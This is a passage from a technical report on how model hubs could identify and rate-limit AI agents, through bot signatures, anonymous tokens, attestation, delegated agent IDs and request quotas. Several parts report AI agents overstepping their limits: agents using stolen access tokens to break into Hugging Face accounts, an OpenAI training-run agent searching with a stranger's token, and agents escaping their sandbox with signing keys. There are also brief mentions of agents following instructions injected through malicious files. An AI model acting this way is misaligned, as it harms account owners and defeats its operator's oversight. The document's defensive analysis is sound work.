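Web Bot Auth is still a draft. The IETF approved a working group for it on 23 October 2025. The group's charter, in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, set deadlines of April 2026 for submitting the technical specifications for approval and August 2026 for submitting a guide to running the system, but the group missed both. It adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF, and that version expires on 5 March 2027.

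Disagreement about the group's purpose probably contributed to the delay. At a meeting in November 2025, several participants asked the group to define the problem before discussing solutions, and the chairs dropped the planned presentations. One chair acknowledged that many in the room disagreed with the charter, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). The July 2026 agenda allotted 40 minutes each to the signature draft and a rival proposal for anonymous authentication (IETF, 2026).

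The charter is a poor fit for model hubs because it covers websites that mainly serve people and excludes APIs, which carry much of a hub's agent traffic. A hub could still check signatures on API requests, because signed requests are ordinary web requests with extra headers, but the group isn't designing for that case.

Operators also face incompatible versions. The September draft requires agents to write Signature-Agent in the form shown above, with a name such as "sig1" before the address. According to Cloudflare's instructions, last updated in August, agents must use an older form without the name, and verification fails if they use the newer one. A hub that starts now should accept both forms, which the draft allows.

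Cloudflare proposed a second method in 2025, in which the client presents a certificate while setting up the encrypted connection. A participant at the November meeting thought this would cost less. Browsers handle it badly, because a person without a certificate may get an error they can't get past, and Cloudflare gave priority to signatures. This problem hardly affects a hub's command-line clients, so a hub that supplies its own client software could consider either method.

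### Operators that sign and networks that verify

OpenAI was an early adopter. In Cloudflare's May 2025 announcement, an OpenAI engineer said the company signed every request from Operator, its browsing agent at the time. Lee's *The age of agents* (August 2025) lists the first four agents in Cloudflare's signed agents programme: ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose. Browserbase and Anchor Browser rent out browsers that agents control remotely, and Goose is an open-source agent from the payments company Block. Cloudflare also signs requests from its own remote browser.

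Amazon's AgentCore Browser, another remote browser for agents, also signs its requests. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) reports that Vercel, Shopify and Visa have implemented the protocol in some form. According to *web-bot-auth*, a guide on a personal blog, Google is experimenting with signatures for one of its agents.

Cloudflare verifies signatures for the sites it protects. The same guide reports that Amazon's cloud firewall has verified them since November 2025, and that Vercel does too. A site can also check signatures itself, using sample code that Cloudflare has published.

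It is unclear how much agent traffic carries a signature. Cloudflare's public directory lists the agents the company recognises, but not the share of agent requests that are signed.

Most of these signers run browsers in the cloud, where the operator can keep the private key on its own machines. Protecting the key is harder for coding agents on users' computers, because if every copy contained the same key, any user could extract it and sign as the operator. The operator could route requests through its own servers, but this adds cost and lets it see what users download. It could also give each installation its own key, but Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person can be used to track them. Signing may therefore spread more slowly among coding agents, which make up most of the agents that use a hub.

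### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key matching a public key published at the stated address signed the listed parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the site should allow the request. Anyone with a website can publish a key, so an operator that gets a bad reputation can abandon one address and set up another. The draft isn't designed to prevent this because it is meant for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

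Cloudflare therefore requires more than a signature before it calls a bot "verified". Cloudflare's *Verified bots* says that a bot must identify itself honestly and behave well, for example by keeping to a reasonable request rate. A signature can meet the first requirement, though Cloudflare still accepts published IP addresses and reverse DNS lookups too. Cloudflare has to judge the second from the bot's conduct.

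The signature also does not identify the person behind the task. AgentCore Browser began with one key for the whole service, so sites could not tell its customers apart. Amazon planned to give each customer a key once the protocol matured, which would let sites distinguish customers but not their individual users. Since July 2026, Cloudflare has marked each verified bot as "direct" if a single operator controls it or "intermediary" if many different people can. It is also testing a header that identifies the party for whom an intermediary sends a request.

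Two signatures on one request don't establish who is responsible for it either. In an example from the draft, Alice's agent signs a request and passes it to a remote browser, which adds a second signature covering the first. The signatures show that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

A site can't tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a person, an old script, or an agent whose developer hasn't added signing. Most web requests are unsigned, so blocking unsigned traffic on a hub would mostly stop people and ordinary build systems.

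### The objection that large networks become gatekeepers

Any site can check a signature, but many will leave verification to a network such as Cloudflare. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that Cloudflare then decides which agents are trusted on the web. To be listed, an operator has to apply, satisfy Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare delists agents that become inactive.

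The Web Bot Auth draft lets a site fetch the key of an operator it has never dealt with, but Cloudflare's instructions say that operators should register their keys and wait for approval before Cloudflare will verify their requests.

At the November 2025 meeting, Daniel Gillmor raised a broader worry. He argued that if sites and bots keep trying to outwit each other anyway, signing would mainly create a fast lane for well-resourced companies. He gave the example of a consumer organisation's bot that checks what price a shop shows to anonymous visitors. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it a different price. Mark Nottingham, who had presented the case for the work in July on Cloudflare's behalf, agreed that centralisation was a risk, because established bots would build up reputations over time. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, likewise warn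 that sites could single out bots that act in the public interest.

Cloudflare proposes letting anyone publish a list of trusted agents. A university, for example, could publish one for research agents. Each list would be a plain file of addresses where sites can find keys, and a site could combine lists from several sources. Cloudflare's customers can also ask it to turn off its own verification so that they can check signatures themselves.

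Signing is also cheaper for a small operator than the method it would replace, because it needs a website and a key rather than an expensive dedicated block of addresses. But a small operator gains little from signing if the sites it visits use Cloudflare's list and never import another. Open lists also don't help the price-checking bot, which needs the shop not to recognise it.

A model hub depends less on the big networks than a small shop does, because it has its own accounts, logs and security staff. It can verify signatures itself and decide whether to trust an operator based on that operator's conduct on the hub.

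### Limits that a model hub could tie to an operator

Meunier and Major expect sites to log, limit or block operators that sign their requests, much as sites now do with network addresses. On a hub, this would help most with downloads that need no login. Without a token, the hub has little except the network address to identify who is making requests, so one busy agent can use up the allowance of everyone who shares its cloud address. A signature lets the hub count requests from that agent's operator separately.

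A hub should still limit requests that carry an access token mainly by account. If it allows an operator 100 requests a second and the operator has 5,000 active users, an equal split gives each user one request every 50 seconds. Without account limits, a single runaway agent could use the whole allowance. The hub should keep the operator's limit as a backstop for a fault that affects many of the operator's agents at once.

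Operators could also state in advance how much traffic to expect. Cloudflare has proposed an "agent card", a file with the operator's name, a contact address and an expected request rate. The sample card gives an average of 10 requests a second and a maximum of 100. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) develops the idea. If an operator's agents went far above their stated maximum, the hub could slow them down and write to the contact address without first having to identify the operator.

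The hub should give an unfamiliar operator the same allowance as unsigned traffic and raise it after a period of good conduct. If every new signing address got a generous allowance, an operator could multiply its quota by registering more domains. As with labels, if the allowance were lower than for unsigned traffic, honest operators would stop signing.

A hub could also let users who run all their jobs through one agent service restrict an access token to requests signed by that service. A thief who found the token in a public file could not use it outside the service without the service's private key. The restriction would have to be optional because some people use the same token in their own scripts.

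Checking the signature on every request takes computing time, which adds up when an agent fetches thousands of small files. The draft suggests checking one signature and then issuing a temporary pass for the requests that follow. Someone could steal the pass too, so it should expire no later than the signature. If the hub redirects a download to a storage server with a different hostname, the agent has to sign again because the first signature is valid only for the hub.

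### Agents that have escaped their operator's control

Signatures would not have identified the agents behind the July 2026 intrusion, because their traffic came through other people's machines. Requiring signatures for uploads might have slowed the agents, but it would also have blocked uploads from every customer whose scripts don't sign requests.

If the private key is inside the agent's sandbox, an agent that escapes can take the key with it and sign any request, and sites that trust the operator may treat it better than an unknown agent. The operator should keep the key on a separate gateway that signs traffic as it leaves the company's network. An agent that bypasses the gateway then sends unsigned requests and loses any privileges that sites attach to the signature.

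A signing gateway could help with agents that misbehave while still sending their requests through it. In May 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run searched Hugging Face with a stranger's exposed token. If that request had passed through such a gateway, Hugging Face would have seen OpenAI's signature next to a token from an unrelated account.

That combination would be suspicious only if the signature distinguished OpenAI's research systems from its products, since many customers legitimately use ChatGPT with their own Hugging Face accounts. Meunier and Major recommend separate keys and directories for agents an operator wants to tell apart. If OpenAI had a directory reserved for research, a hub that received an outside customer's token in a request signed with a key from that directory could treat the token as probably stolen, revoke it and contact OpenAI the same day. But the agents that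 Cloudflare and Lee name as signers are all products, and operators would have to start signing their research traffic too.

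## Anonymous tokens, device attestation and agent IDs

A Web Bot Auth signature identifies the operator that sent a request, but it doesn't show whether one of that operator's users is taking more than their share or whether anyone authorized the agent to act. Other kinds of credential fill these gaps, and they differ mainly in what they reveal and to whom. Anonymous tokens let a client prove that it is within a quota without identifying itself. Attestation is a signed statement from a device or server about the software it is running. Agent IDs with delegated authority identify the agent, the user it is acting for, and the permission it has.

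### Blind signatures

Most anonymous tokens on the web use Privacy Pass, an IETF-standardised protocol. According to Mozilla (2026), it began in 2018 as a way to spare users of Tor, an anonymity network, from Cloudflare's repeated CAPTCHAs. A client solves one CAPTCHA for an issuer and receives a batch of tokens, then gives one to each site it visits instead of solving another CAPTCHA. The site can check that the token is genuine, but neither the site nor the issuer can tell which client received it.

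This is possible because the issuer signs each token without seeing it, using a blind signature. In a toy example, the issuer's public key is the modulus 55 and the exponent 3, and its private exponent is 27. Every result is reduced to its remainder after division by 55.

1. The client chooses 9 as its message and 2 as a secret blinding factor. It calculates 9 × 2³ = 72, which leaves 17, and sends 17 to the issuer.
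2. The issuer raises 17 to the power 27, which leaves 8, and returns 8.
3. The client divides 8 by its blinding factor and gets 4. This is the signature on 9.
4. The client gives 9 and 4 to a site. The site cubes 4 to get 64, which leaves 9. That matches the message, so the signature is valid.

The public and private exponents cancel, so signing turns 2³ back into 2, which the client can then remove. With modulus *n*, public exponent *e*, private exponent *d*, message *m* and blinding factor *r*, the issuer returns (*m* × *r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *m*ᵈ × *r* modulo *n*, and the client divides by *r* to get the ordinary signature *m*ᵈ.

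The issuer saw 17 and 8, while the site saw 9 and 4. They couldn't link the two pairs by sharing them, because 17 could equally have come from the message 21 with a blinding factor of 3 (21 × 27 = 567, which also leaves a remainder of 17).

Anyone can factor 55 into 5 and 11 and calculate the private exponent from them, but nobody can currently do this for a typical real modulus, which has 617 digits. Real messages are long random strings, so two clients will practically never choose the same one.

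### Adding a limit for each client

The simplest way to limit a client is to limit how many tokens it gets. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) gives the example of 100 tokens per user per hour. The site keeps a list of used tokens and refuses repeats. For agents, the company that runs the agent service would log its users in and vouch for each one to the issuer. A hub could then throttle one user who sends too many requests through a popular agent, without affecting the agent's other users or learning who any of them are.

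Cloudflare finds three problems with using blind signatures this way. Each token requires a separate signature from the issuer and about half a kilobyte of traffic. A client can't safely use the same token at two sites, because the sites could compare tokens and link the visits. A site also can't cancel tokens that a client already holds, so an attacker can keep using its tokens until they run out.

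Two newer designs replace the batch of tokens with a single reusable credential. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies one of them, ARC, which a client can present a fixed number of times without the presentations being linkable to each other. Each presentation includes a tag calculated from the client's secret, information such as the site's name, and a number up to the limit. A client that goes over the limit has to reuse a number, which produces a tag the site has already received. Because the site's name changes the tag, the client gets a separate allowance at each site.

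Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) work more like a prepaid card. The credential holds a hidden balance, and the client spends part of it and gets the rest back as what the IRTF, the IETF's research counterpart, calls "anonymous change". In Cloudflare's demonstration, a credential starts with three credits, and after one request the client has a new credential with two.

The client proves that it has enough credit by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, to prove that a balance of 12 isn't negative, the client shows that it knows hidden binary digits (1, 1, 0, 0) that represent the balance. The site deducts credits for the request without learning the balance. It can deduct more for a suspicious request, or refuse to return a new credential, which ends the client's access.

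With ACT, the client must wait for each response before it can make the next request, so a program that downloads twenty files at once would need twenty credentials. ARC allows parallel requests, but a site can't revoke an ARC credential on its own.

Cloudflare's benchmarks give a rough estimate of the resources needed for a quota of 1,000 requests. The table also includes VOPRF tokens, a faster kind of Privacy Pass token.

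| Scheme | Server time to issue | Server time to check | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind signatures (RSA) | 2.7 seconds | 0.04 seconds | 0.8 MB |
| VOPRF tokens | 0.1 seconds | 0.06 seconds | 0.2 MB |
| ARC | 0.001 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 0.3 MB |
| ACT | 0.0003 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 2 MB |

A hub could handle even ACT, since checking 1,000 requests a second would occupy about two processor cores. A bigger restriction is that checking ARC, ACT or VOPRF tokens requires the issuer's secret key. That suits a hub that issues credentials to its own users, but an outside company would have to share its key with every site that accepted its tokens.

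On 22 July 2026, the IETF group developing ARC stopped work on it, according to the document history of Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026). The group had not found an attractive version whose privacy would survive quantum computers. Someone could record ARC traffic today and use a future quantum computer to link it to particular clients. The blinding in the toy example doesn't have this weakness, because no amount of computing can show which of the possible messages the client chose.

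### Endorsements from other sites

A quota must be tied to something scarce, or an attacker will collect more quotas. Accounts are only moderately scarce, and a first-time visitor doesn't have one. In May 2026 Mozilla, Cloudflare, the Chrome team and others met to sketch a system that lets a site rely on a visitor's standing elsewhere. Mozilla calls the design PACT, and *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) sets it out as a draft standard.

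Suppose a researcher pays for a VPN, a service that hides their network address, and wants to download a public model from a model hub without logging in. The VPN company acts as an "anchor" and gives the researcher's browser an endorsement. The browser exchanges the endorsement at the hub for a credential good for, say, 500 requests. The hub learns that an anchor it trusts has vouched for the visitor, but not which one. The VPN company doesn't learn that its customer used the endorsement at the hub. At present, the hub could only limit requests from the address that the VPN's customers share.

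An agent could use its user's credential in the same way. Schlesinger reports that participants in the May workshop counted browser agents as user agents, the same category as browsers. The hub couldn't tell from the credential whether the person or the agent made the request, and the user would lose access if the agent misbehaved. An agent's operator could instead run its own anchor, and each site could decide whether to accept it.

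Rescorla and Barnes apply the same cryptography to bots in general, in a draft proposed to the Web Bot Auth group as an alternative to signatures. A site could limit each bot's requests, or admit only bots that meet some standard, but it couldn't block a particular bot or audit what one had done. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that some abuse, such as trying stolen passwords on many accounts, becomes harder to detect. If registration is cheap, a bot can also register several times.

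Extra endorsements multiply a client's access. Schlesinger and colleagues express the total as *X* × *E*, where *X* is the number of requests a client can make before the site revokes its credential and *E* is the number of endorsements it holds. An attacker with five endorsements and 100 requests on each gets 500 requests. The site can't give more requests to visitors with better endorsements, because it doesn't know which anchor each endorsement came from. Mozilla notes that the starting allowance therefore has to suit the weakest anchor on the list.

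This would work well for public downloads, where a hub mainly needs to control volume, but poorly for uploads. The July intruders did their damage with a handful of malicious datasets, which any reasonable quota would have allowed. Hugging Face had to connect actions across several accounts to understand the attack. An agent with a stolen access token might also be able to collect endorsements in the owner's name.

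### What a device or server can attest

Attestation starts from the hardware. When a server with a suitable security chip starts up, it calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it. (A hash is a short value that changes if the software changes.) The chip combines the hashes into a running value:

new value = H(old value, hash of the next piece of software)

Here H is the hash function. Changing any piece of software, or the order in which the pieces load, changes the final value. To check the server, a platform sends it a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with the final value, using a key that should never leave the chip. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the key with a certificate. The platform then compares the final value with those it expects from approved software.

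A platform that relies on attestation has to trust the manufacturer, whoever decides which software counts as approved, and anyone with physical access to the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) attached a device costing under $1,000 to servers' memory and extracted secret attestation keys from some fully updated machines. An attacker with such a key can forge attestations for software that isn't running. An operator that owns its servers has the physical access this attack requires.

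Server attestation could still help an honest operator give a hub evidence, rather than just its word, that its agents' traffic passes through a particular gateway with particular restrictions. Chipmakers are moving in this direction. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes an Nvidia platform that combines controls on a running agent with optional hardware monitoring.

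But a measurement covers the software the machine loaded, not what the agent later reads or decides. If an agent follows instructions on a malicious web page and uploads someone's private files, the measurement doesn't change, because the harness and model are still the approved ones.

Customers of compute hosts can also rent "confidential" machines, which use attestation to prove that the host can't read their memory. Keeping the memory private protects customers' data and models but hides the process names a host might use to detect a cryptocurrency miner. The host can still see outgoing connections and how busy the machine is.

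Attestation by phones and laptops mainly serves websites. Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, combine it with Privacy Pass. Apple's system checks the device, and the user gets a limited batch of tokens that websites can't link to one another. The user has to trust that the party checking the device and the separate party issuing the tokens won't collude, because together they could track the user. Google's Web Environment Integrity, which Google abandoned in 2023, would have given sites more detail by attesting to the browser, the operating system and the device.

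Attesting that a device is genuine doesn't show that a person is using it. The Mac in Wang's experiment was genuine and would have passed attestation whichever of the three agents was using it. A program can also operate a rack of genuine phones. Apple's tokens are useful because getting many quotas means paying for many devices, not because the tokens detect people.

A model hub that required such tokens would block most of its legitimate traffic, because training clusters and build systems run on Linux servers that have no Apple device to provide attestation.

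### Credentials for being a person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that an issuer gives to each person only once. The holder can show a site that they are a person without revealing which person. The site sees the same pseudonym on every visit, so it can limit each person to one account, but two sites can't link the same person's pseudonyms.

The issuer learns much more about each person than the site does, because it has to make sure that nobody enrols twice. A government could check for duplicates using its existing identity records, while World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises.

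These credentials show that a person enrolled at some point, but not that the person is at the keyboard now. The holder can give the credential to an agent, and in many cases should be able to. On a compute platform, the credentials would therefore be better for sharing free GPU time fairly than for detecting agents. They would stop one person from claiming many free allowances, unless that person bought other people's credentials.

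### Agent IDs and a chain of permission

Agent IDs are designed to reveal more than anonymous tokens do. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Others could use the ID to look up information about the system, including its safety certifications and whom to contact when it malfunctions. Hugging Face needed such a contact in July. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds ways to link an agent to a person or company accountable for it, and compares the whole set of tools to the infrastructure that makes ordinary internet services trustworthy.

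An ID alone doesn't show that a user allowed the agent to do anything. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards used for "log in with" buttons and for letting one program use an account on another service. The design uses one token to identify the user, another to identify the agent, and a delegation token to link the two and state what the agent may do.

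Suppose Ana has an account on a model hub and asks an agent service at agents.example to fine-tune a model for her. A chain of permission might look like this:

| Step | Granted by | Scope | Expires | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's account | The hub | Everything in her 12 repositories | No fixed date | The hub |
| Ana to agents.example | Ana | Read all 12, write to two | 31 December 2026 | Ana or the hub |
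| agents.example to agent instance 4821 | agents.example | Read one, write to one | 1 December 2026, 18:00 | agents.example, Ana or the hub |

When instance 4821 sends a request, the hub checks that each of the three steps has a valid signature and that nobody has revoked it. The instance can do only what all three steps allow, and only until the earliest of their expiry times. It therefore can't delete a repository, although Ana could, and agents.example can't give the instance rights that Ana never gave to agents.example.

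When something goes wrong, the hub can also respond more precisely than it could with an ordinary access token, which lets it act only on the account. It can revoke instance 4821 and leave Ana's other jobs running. If many instances from agents.example misbehave, it can revoke everything that customers have delegated to that company without closing any customer's account.

Revocation works immediately only if the hub checks for it on every request. If the hub relies on expiry instead, a credential with lifetime *T* keeps working for an average of *T*/2 after it is stolen, assuming the theft happens at a random time in its life. For a one-hour credential, that is half an hour, which is far too long for uploads. In July the agents got their first production credentials three minutes after uploading a dataset. A hub issues its own tokens and can look them up with little computation, so it has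 little reason to skip the check.

Short token lifetimes would also have helped, because one-hour tokens left in a public dataset would very likely have expired before the agents found them. Long jobs would have to renew their credentials every hour, but the hub could use each renewal to check that the user still wants the job to run.

Delegation can't prevent an agent from doing harm within the scope it was granted. If instructions in a malicious file cause instance 4821 to upload something harmful to the one repository it may write to, every signature will be valid. The hub will still know whom to notify and which instance to stop.

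### NIST and other bodies in 2026

Much of the 2026 work on putting these ideas into practice has gone through NIST, the US government's standards institute. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It requested comments on many of the unsettled points in the chain above, including what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should last beyond one task, how an agent can prove its authority, and how to revoke its keys.

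Companies already use most of the standards that Booth and colleagues are considering. OAuth would handle permissions, as it already does in the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to outside tools. SPIFFE gives running programs their own cryptographic identities, and SCIM could create and revoke agents' identities across several systems at once.

This project will give a model hub limited help, at least at first. It concentrates on agents that a company runs on its own systems, and its first phase leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones a hub most needs to identify. The choice is understandable, because a company can require its own agents to carry credentials, while a hub can only ask outside agents to do so.

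Progress has also been slow. The paper drew more than 600 responses, but Galluzzo (2026) still described the demonstration project as "planned" in the notice for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has meanwhile published blog posts on the subject, including a set of design tenets in October. In a post that draws on the public comments, NIST warns against returning to outdated security practices in the rush to deploy agents, and says identity management has had many of the same problems for decades.

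NIST's guidelines on protecting access tokens may be more useful to platforms right now. The final version, published in September, is meant to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers (NIST, 2026). According to Jadhav (2026), it covers how cloud providers and government agencies should issue, verify and revoke tokens, including those for APIs. OpenAI's agents used exposed tokens to get into Hugging Face accounts in both May and July.

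Other organisations are at a similarly early stage. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST that people expect finer control over agents than deployed identity systems can yet provide. The Coalition for Secure AI released version 1.0 of its guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), in March. Doug Cossa, a senior US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

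### Who learns what, and what exists

| Credential | What the platform learns | What others learn | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass token | An issuer it trusts approved this client | The issuer may know the user, but can't match a token to them | Deployed by Apple, Chrome and Kagi, a search engine |
| ARC | The client is within a fixed limit | As for Privacy Pass | Draft, which the IETF group has dropped |
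| ACT | The client has enough credit | As for Privacy Pass | Draft, with a public demonstration |
| MoLE | One of several trusted sites vouched for the client | The anchor knows the user, but not where they use the endorsement | Draft |
| Device attestation | The device and its software are genuine | The manufacturer knows the device | Apple's version deployed, Google's abandoned |
| Server attestation | Which software the server loaded | The manufacturer vouches for the chip | Deployed for cloud servers |
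| Personhood credential | A distinct person enrolled | The issuer can recognise the person | World's version deployed, others mostly papers |
| Delegated agent ID | The user, operator, instance and scope | The operator knows the user and the task | OAuth deployed, the full chain only a paper |

Mozilla attributes the success of current Privacy Pass deployments partly to their small scale, since a few companies agreed in advance on who issues tokens and who accepts them. An open system in which any site can vouch for anyone is much harder to build. The IETF lists the July 2026 MoLE draft by Schlesinger and colleagues as an individual draft, meaning that no working group had adopted it. The draft's section on how sites would detect an anchor that vouches for abusers contains only a note about what to write there.

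### People without the right credential

Any credential can shut out people who can't get one. Mozilla objects that wide use of Apple's tokens would make access to the web depend on expensive hardware from a few manufacturers. Someone who builds a new browser or runs their own operating system might be unable to get access.

Mozilla proposes that sites accept many kinds of evidence, such as a subscription, a phone number or an account in good standing, and fall back on a CAPTCHA or a login for visitors who have none. This would exclude far fewer people if sites accepted a wide range of evidence. Mozilla concedes that sites may, out of caution, trust only a few large providers, which would become new gatekeepers.

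A hub can avoid most of the problem by using credentials only to raise a client's limits. Clients without credentials would keep their current limits, so a student with an old laptop could still download a model.

### Tracking

A chain of IDs from user to agent instance gives the platform a detailed record of who uses which agent for what. The added intrusion is modest on a hub where the user is logged in, because the hub can already identify the account. It would be much greater if every website asked for the same ID. An operator could reduce the risk by giving each site a different identifier for the same user and keeping the key that links them for use in investigations.

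Anonymous credentials protect users better, though not completely. Schlesinger and colleagues warn that a client's network address, software and request timing can still identify it. Repeated checks can also identify a client. A dishonest site could give every client a different starting balance, then charge one credit at a time until a check fails. The number of successful charges would reveal the starting balance, which identifies the client. Schlesinger and colleagues recommend that the client's software limit how many checks it answers in one visit. Hiding the anchor also gives no protection if a site trusts only one, because the site already knows which anchor it is.

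### Resale

People can sell their credentials or lend them to an agent they know nothing about. The cryptography doesn't prevent this, because a buyer with the right secret looks exactly like the seller. Tying the secret to a chip in the seller's phone makes it harder to copy, but the seller can still leave the phone connected and rent out access to it.

Low limits make resale less worthwhile. If each credential allows 1,000 requests a day, an attacker who wants a million a day has to buy 1,000 credentials, which would cost $100 at ten cents each or $10,000 at $10 each. The price depends on what the seller stands to lose. Few people would sell the account that holds their own models for a few dollars, but many would sell a spare phone number. A hub that accepts outside endorsements should therefore prefer anchors whose users would lose something valuable if the anchor caught them selling.

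Price is a weak defence when the attacker needs only a few requests. It would deter someone copying an entire hub, but not someone uploading a single malicious dataset.

### One identity behind thousands of agents

About 700 agents took part in the July attack, and they shared a small set of tokens. One user or company can legitimately run that many agents. The platform can't tell which of them is causing trouble from an ID that names only the responsible party. But if each instance has its own ID, the owner can easily create new identities.

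A platform should attach quotas to the user or operator and use instance IDs only to find and stop individual agents. If each instance had its own quota of 1,000 requests an hour, a user could start 1,000 instances and make a million requests an hour. With a shared quota, the user would still have only 1,000 requests an hour to divide among their agents.

Instance IDs also fail if agents can use one another's, as the July agents did with stolen tokens. A signing gateway that holds each instance's private key makes this harder. An agent that copied another's credential would still lack the key to sign its request, so the hub could refuse it.

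## Request quotas at Hugging Face and Docker Hub

Hubs already limit agents' traffic by counting requests, which requires none of these newer credentials. Hugging Face publishes how many requests it accepts from each kind of customer. So does Docker Hub, which stores container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run). The same quotas apply to people, scripts and agents. Quotas protect a platform from overload, but most agents stay far below them, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 probably did too.

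### Counting a burst of requests

A rate limiter keeps a record of each client's recent requests and refuses new ones once the client reaches its limit. The common methods of keeping that record handle sudden bursts of requests very differently.

With a fixed window, the server divides time into blocks of, say, five minutes and keeps one counter per client, which resets to zero at the start of each block. *Rate Limiting Patterns*, a guide for the Redis database, notes that this takes very little memory.

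A sliding window covers the five minutes before the current request. Scrimba's *Sliding window algorithms* describes an exact version, in which the server stores the time of every request it accepts and counts those within the window. At eight bytes each, the timestamps for a client with a quota of 500,000 requests could take up 4 MB. Another version uses less memory by keeping only the counts for the current and previous five-minute blocks and assuming that requests in the previous block were evenly spread. If the client has made *c* requests in the current block and *p* in the previous one, and a fraction *f* of the current block has passed, the estimate is *c* + *p*(1 − *f*).

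With a token bucket, each client has a store of tokens and uses one per request. These tokens are units of permission, unrelated to access tokens. The server adds tokens at a steady rate until the bucket is full. The bucket's size limits how many requests a client can send in a burst, and the refill rate limits its long-run average request rate.

If the limit is 1,000 requests per five minutes, a client that has been idle can send 1,000 requests one second before a fixed window ends and another 1,000 one second after the next begins.

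| Method | Accepted from the first 1,000 | Accepted from the second 1,000 | When the client can send more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 1,000 | 1,000 | After 4 min 59 s |
| Sliding window, exact | 1,000 | 0 | After 4 min 58 s |
| Sliding window, two counters | 1,000 | 3 | At once, about 3 a second |
| Token bucket holding 1,000 | 1,000 | 6 | At once, about 3 a second |
| Token bucket holding 100 | 100 | 6 | At once, about 3 a second |

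Hugging Face limits free users to 1,000 API calls per fixed five-minute window. A free user can therefore make 2,000 calls within a couple of seconds by making 1,000 at the end of one window and 1,000 at the start of the next. The user then has to wait almost five minutes, so the long-run average stays the same. The burst matters only if it would strain the servers. Apache APISIX's *API Gateway Rate Limiting* says that fixed windows remain widely deployed despite this flaw because they are simple and use few resources.

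A token bucket probably suits agents better. An agent may send nothing for several minutes while its model works, then run a script that requests hundreds of files. A large bucket with a slow refill would allow that burst but stop the agent from repeating it every few seconds.

### Status code 429 and the headers

When a client exceeds its limit, a server normally refuses the request with status code 429, "Too Many Requests", which Nottingham and Fielding defined in *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (2012). The reply can include a Retry-After header, which specifies how long the client should wait. The standard does not specify how servers should identify clients or count their requests.

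Hugging Face also sends two newer headers. If a free user had no API calls left, the reply would look roughly like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 429 Too Many Requests
RateLimit: "api";r=0;t=142
RateLimit-Policy: "fixed window";"api";q=1000;w=300
```

The first header gives the requests remaining (r) and the seconds until the count resets (t). The second gives the quota (q) and the length of the window in seconds (w). *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026) proposes making these headers a standard. It lets a server send them with successful replies too, so that a client can slow down before it reaches the limit.

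The proposal is unfinished. Hugging Face follows its ninth version, and the eleventh was due to expire on 24 November 2026. Lucas Pardue, who reviewed the tenth for the IETF, thought the design seemed sound but marked the document "Not Ready" because of many smaller problems (*draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review*).

Since version 1.2.0, Hugging Face's Python library has read the first header and waited exactly the stated number of seconds before retrying file downloads and long listings. An agent that uses the library therefore slows down without its model having to do anything. If the agent calls the API with curl instead, the refusal goes to the model, which may repeat the command.

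Clear instructions in the refusal would make an agent more likely to choose sensibly. Polli and colleagues define a reply for abnormal usage, which a server can use to tell a client that its requests look malicious or unintentional. An agent stuck in a loop could act on that message, or at least pass it on to its user.

Not every server sends this information. A request to GitLab.com, which hosts code, passes through several layers of limits. According to GitLab's *Rate Limiting*, the outermost layer never sends rate-limit headers, and another sends them only when it refuses a request. GitLab advises clients to use exponential backoff, in which the client waits longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four.

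An exact reset time can also cause trouble, because every waiting client may return at the same second. Polli and colleagues suggest adding a small random delay to the time the server announces. This matters more with agents, since hundreds of them may share one account and run the same library. The headers also depend on clients cooperating, because a client that ignores them can keep sending requests, and the server must use some capacity to refuse each one.

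### Hugging Face's published quotas

Hugging Face's *Hub Rate limits* sets separate quotas for three kinds of request. API calls include searches and the creation of repositories. File requests, which Hugging Face calls "resolvers", download the contents of models and datasets. The third quota covers the pages of the website. These are the limits for each five-minute window:

| Plan | File requests | API calls | Web pages |
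|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, per network address | 3,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Free account | 5,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| PRO account | 12,000 | 2,500 | 400 |
| Team or Academia Hub | 20,000 | 3,000 | 400 |
| Enterprise | 50,000 | 6,000 | 600 |
| Enterprise Plus | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Enterprise Plus with higher limits enabled | 500,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

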